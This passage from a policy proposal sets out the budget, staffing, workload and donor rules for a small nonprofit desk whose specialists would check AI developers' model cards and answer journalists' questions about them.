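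Sealing, signing and storing test records doesn't show whether the tests were any good. A company could keep a perfect record of a test that was far too easy. It could also seal the records of only some of its tests, unless it had to list them all before starting.

### A yearly budget for a shared desk

A small desk could employ two specialists, one for biology and one for cybersecurity and AI agents, and a coordinator to sort questions and publish the answers. The salaries and other costs below are assumptions for an American nonprofit.

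| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | $180,000 each, plus 25% for taxes and benefits | $450,000 |
| Coordinator | $100,000, plus 25% | $125,000 |
| Other experts | 200 hours at $200 | $40,000 |
| AI models and software | See below | $10,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | Enough to answer one subpoena | $60,000 |
| Office, accounting and fundraising | | $65,000 |
| Total | | $750,000 |

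Using AI models to read the cards would be cheap even at a high price per token. A card of 41,000 words comes to about 55,000 tokens. If two models each read it ten times, once for each promise, they would use 1.1 million tokens, which would cost about $55 at $50 per million. Reading seven such cards a month would cost about $4,600 a year.

The total comes to $250,000 for each full-time person. For comparison, the research nonprofit Forethought planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). At that rate, a desk of three would cost about $950,000.

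Each specialist is assumed to work 1,600 hours a year and spend three-quarters of them on cards and questions, which gives the desk 2,400 hours. If every month brought as many cards as September 2026, and each question took two hours, the desk could choose between these workloads:

| How the desk checks cards | Hours on cards | Hours left | Questions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten promises per card, two hours each | 1,980 | 420 | 4 |
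| 50 pages and four promises per card | 816 | 1,584 | 15 |
| Ten promises per card, half an hour each with AI help | 720 | 1,680 | 16 |

The last row depends on AI models cutting the time for each check by three quarters, which nobody has shown they can do. Planning for the middle row would be safer until the desk has measured its own error rate. Fifteen questions a week could serve 30 newsrooms and campaign groups if each asked one every two weeks.

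The same $750,000 could instead pay for seven reporting fellowships at $100,000 each, with $50,000 left for training. The fellows would produce many more articles, but they would still need someone to ask about the biology. A funder who can afford only one should probably choose the desk if newsrooms already have reporters on the subject, and the fellowships if they don't.

The desk would struggle with bursts of work. The first two cards of September needed 52 hours of checking within a few days. The specialists would have had only 48 hours between that Tuesday and Friday, even if they answered no questions. A reporter writing on release day could get a short comment on one test, but not a verdict on the card. Questions about chemical weapons or children's mental health would go to the outside experts, whose 200 hours come to about four a week.

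The desk couldn't afford larger projects, since even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would take 40% to 80% of its yearly budget. It also couldn't demand a company's internal records or strengthen weak rules. To strengthen the rules, Gallagher suggests having an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accounting.

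The desk should take no money from developers, name its donors and say whether any of them hold shares in an AI company. It could also cap each donor's contribution at a quarter of the budget. Losing the largest donor would then cost at most $187,500, less than the cost of one specialist, so the desk could stay open. Losing a specialist to a developer would be harder to manage, since the desk would lose half of its in-house technical knowledge. It should write down how it reaches each answer and keep a list of outside experts who have agreed to step in, so that reporters still have someone to call while it looks for a replacement.
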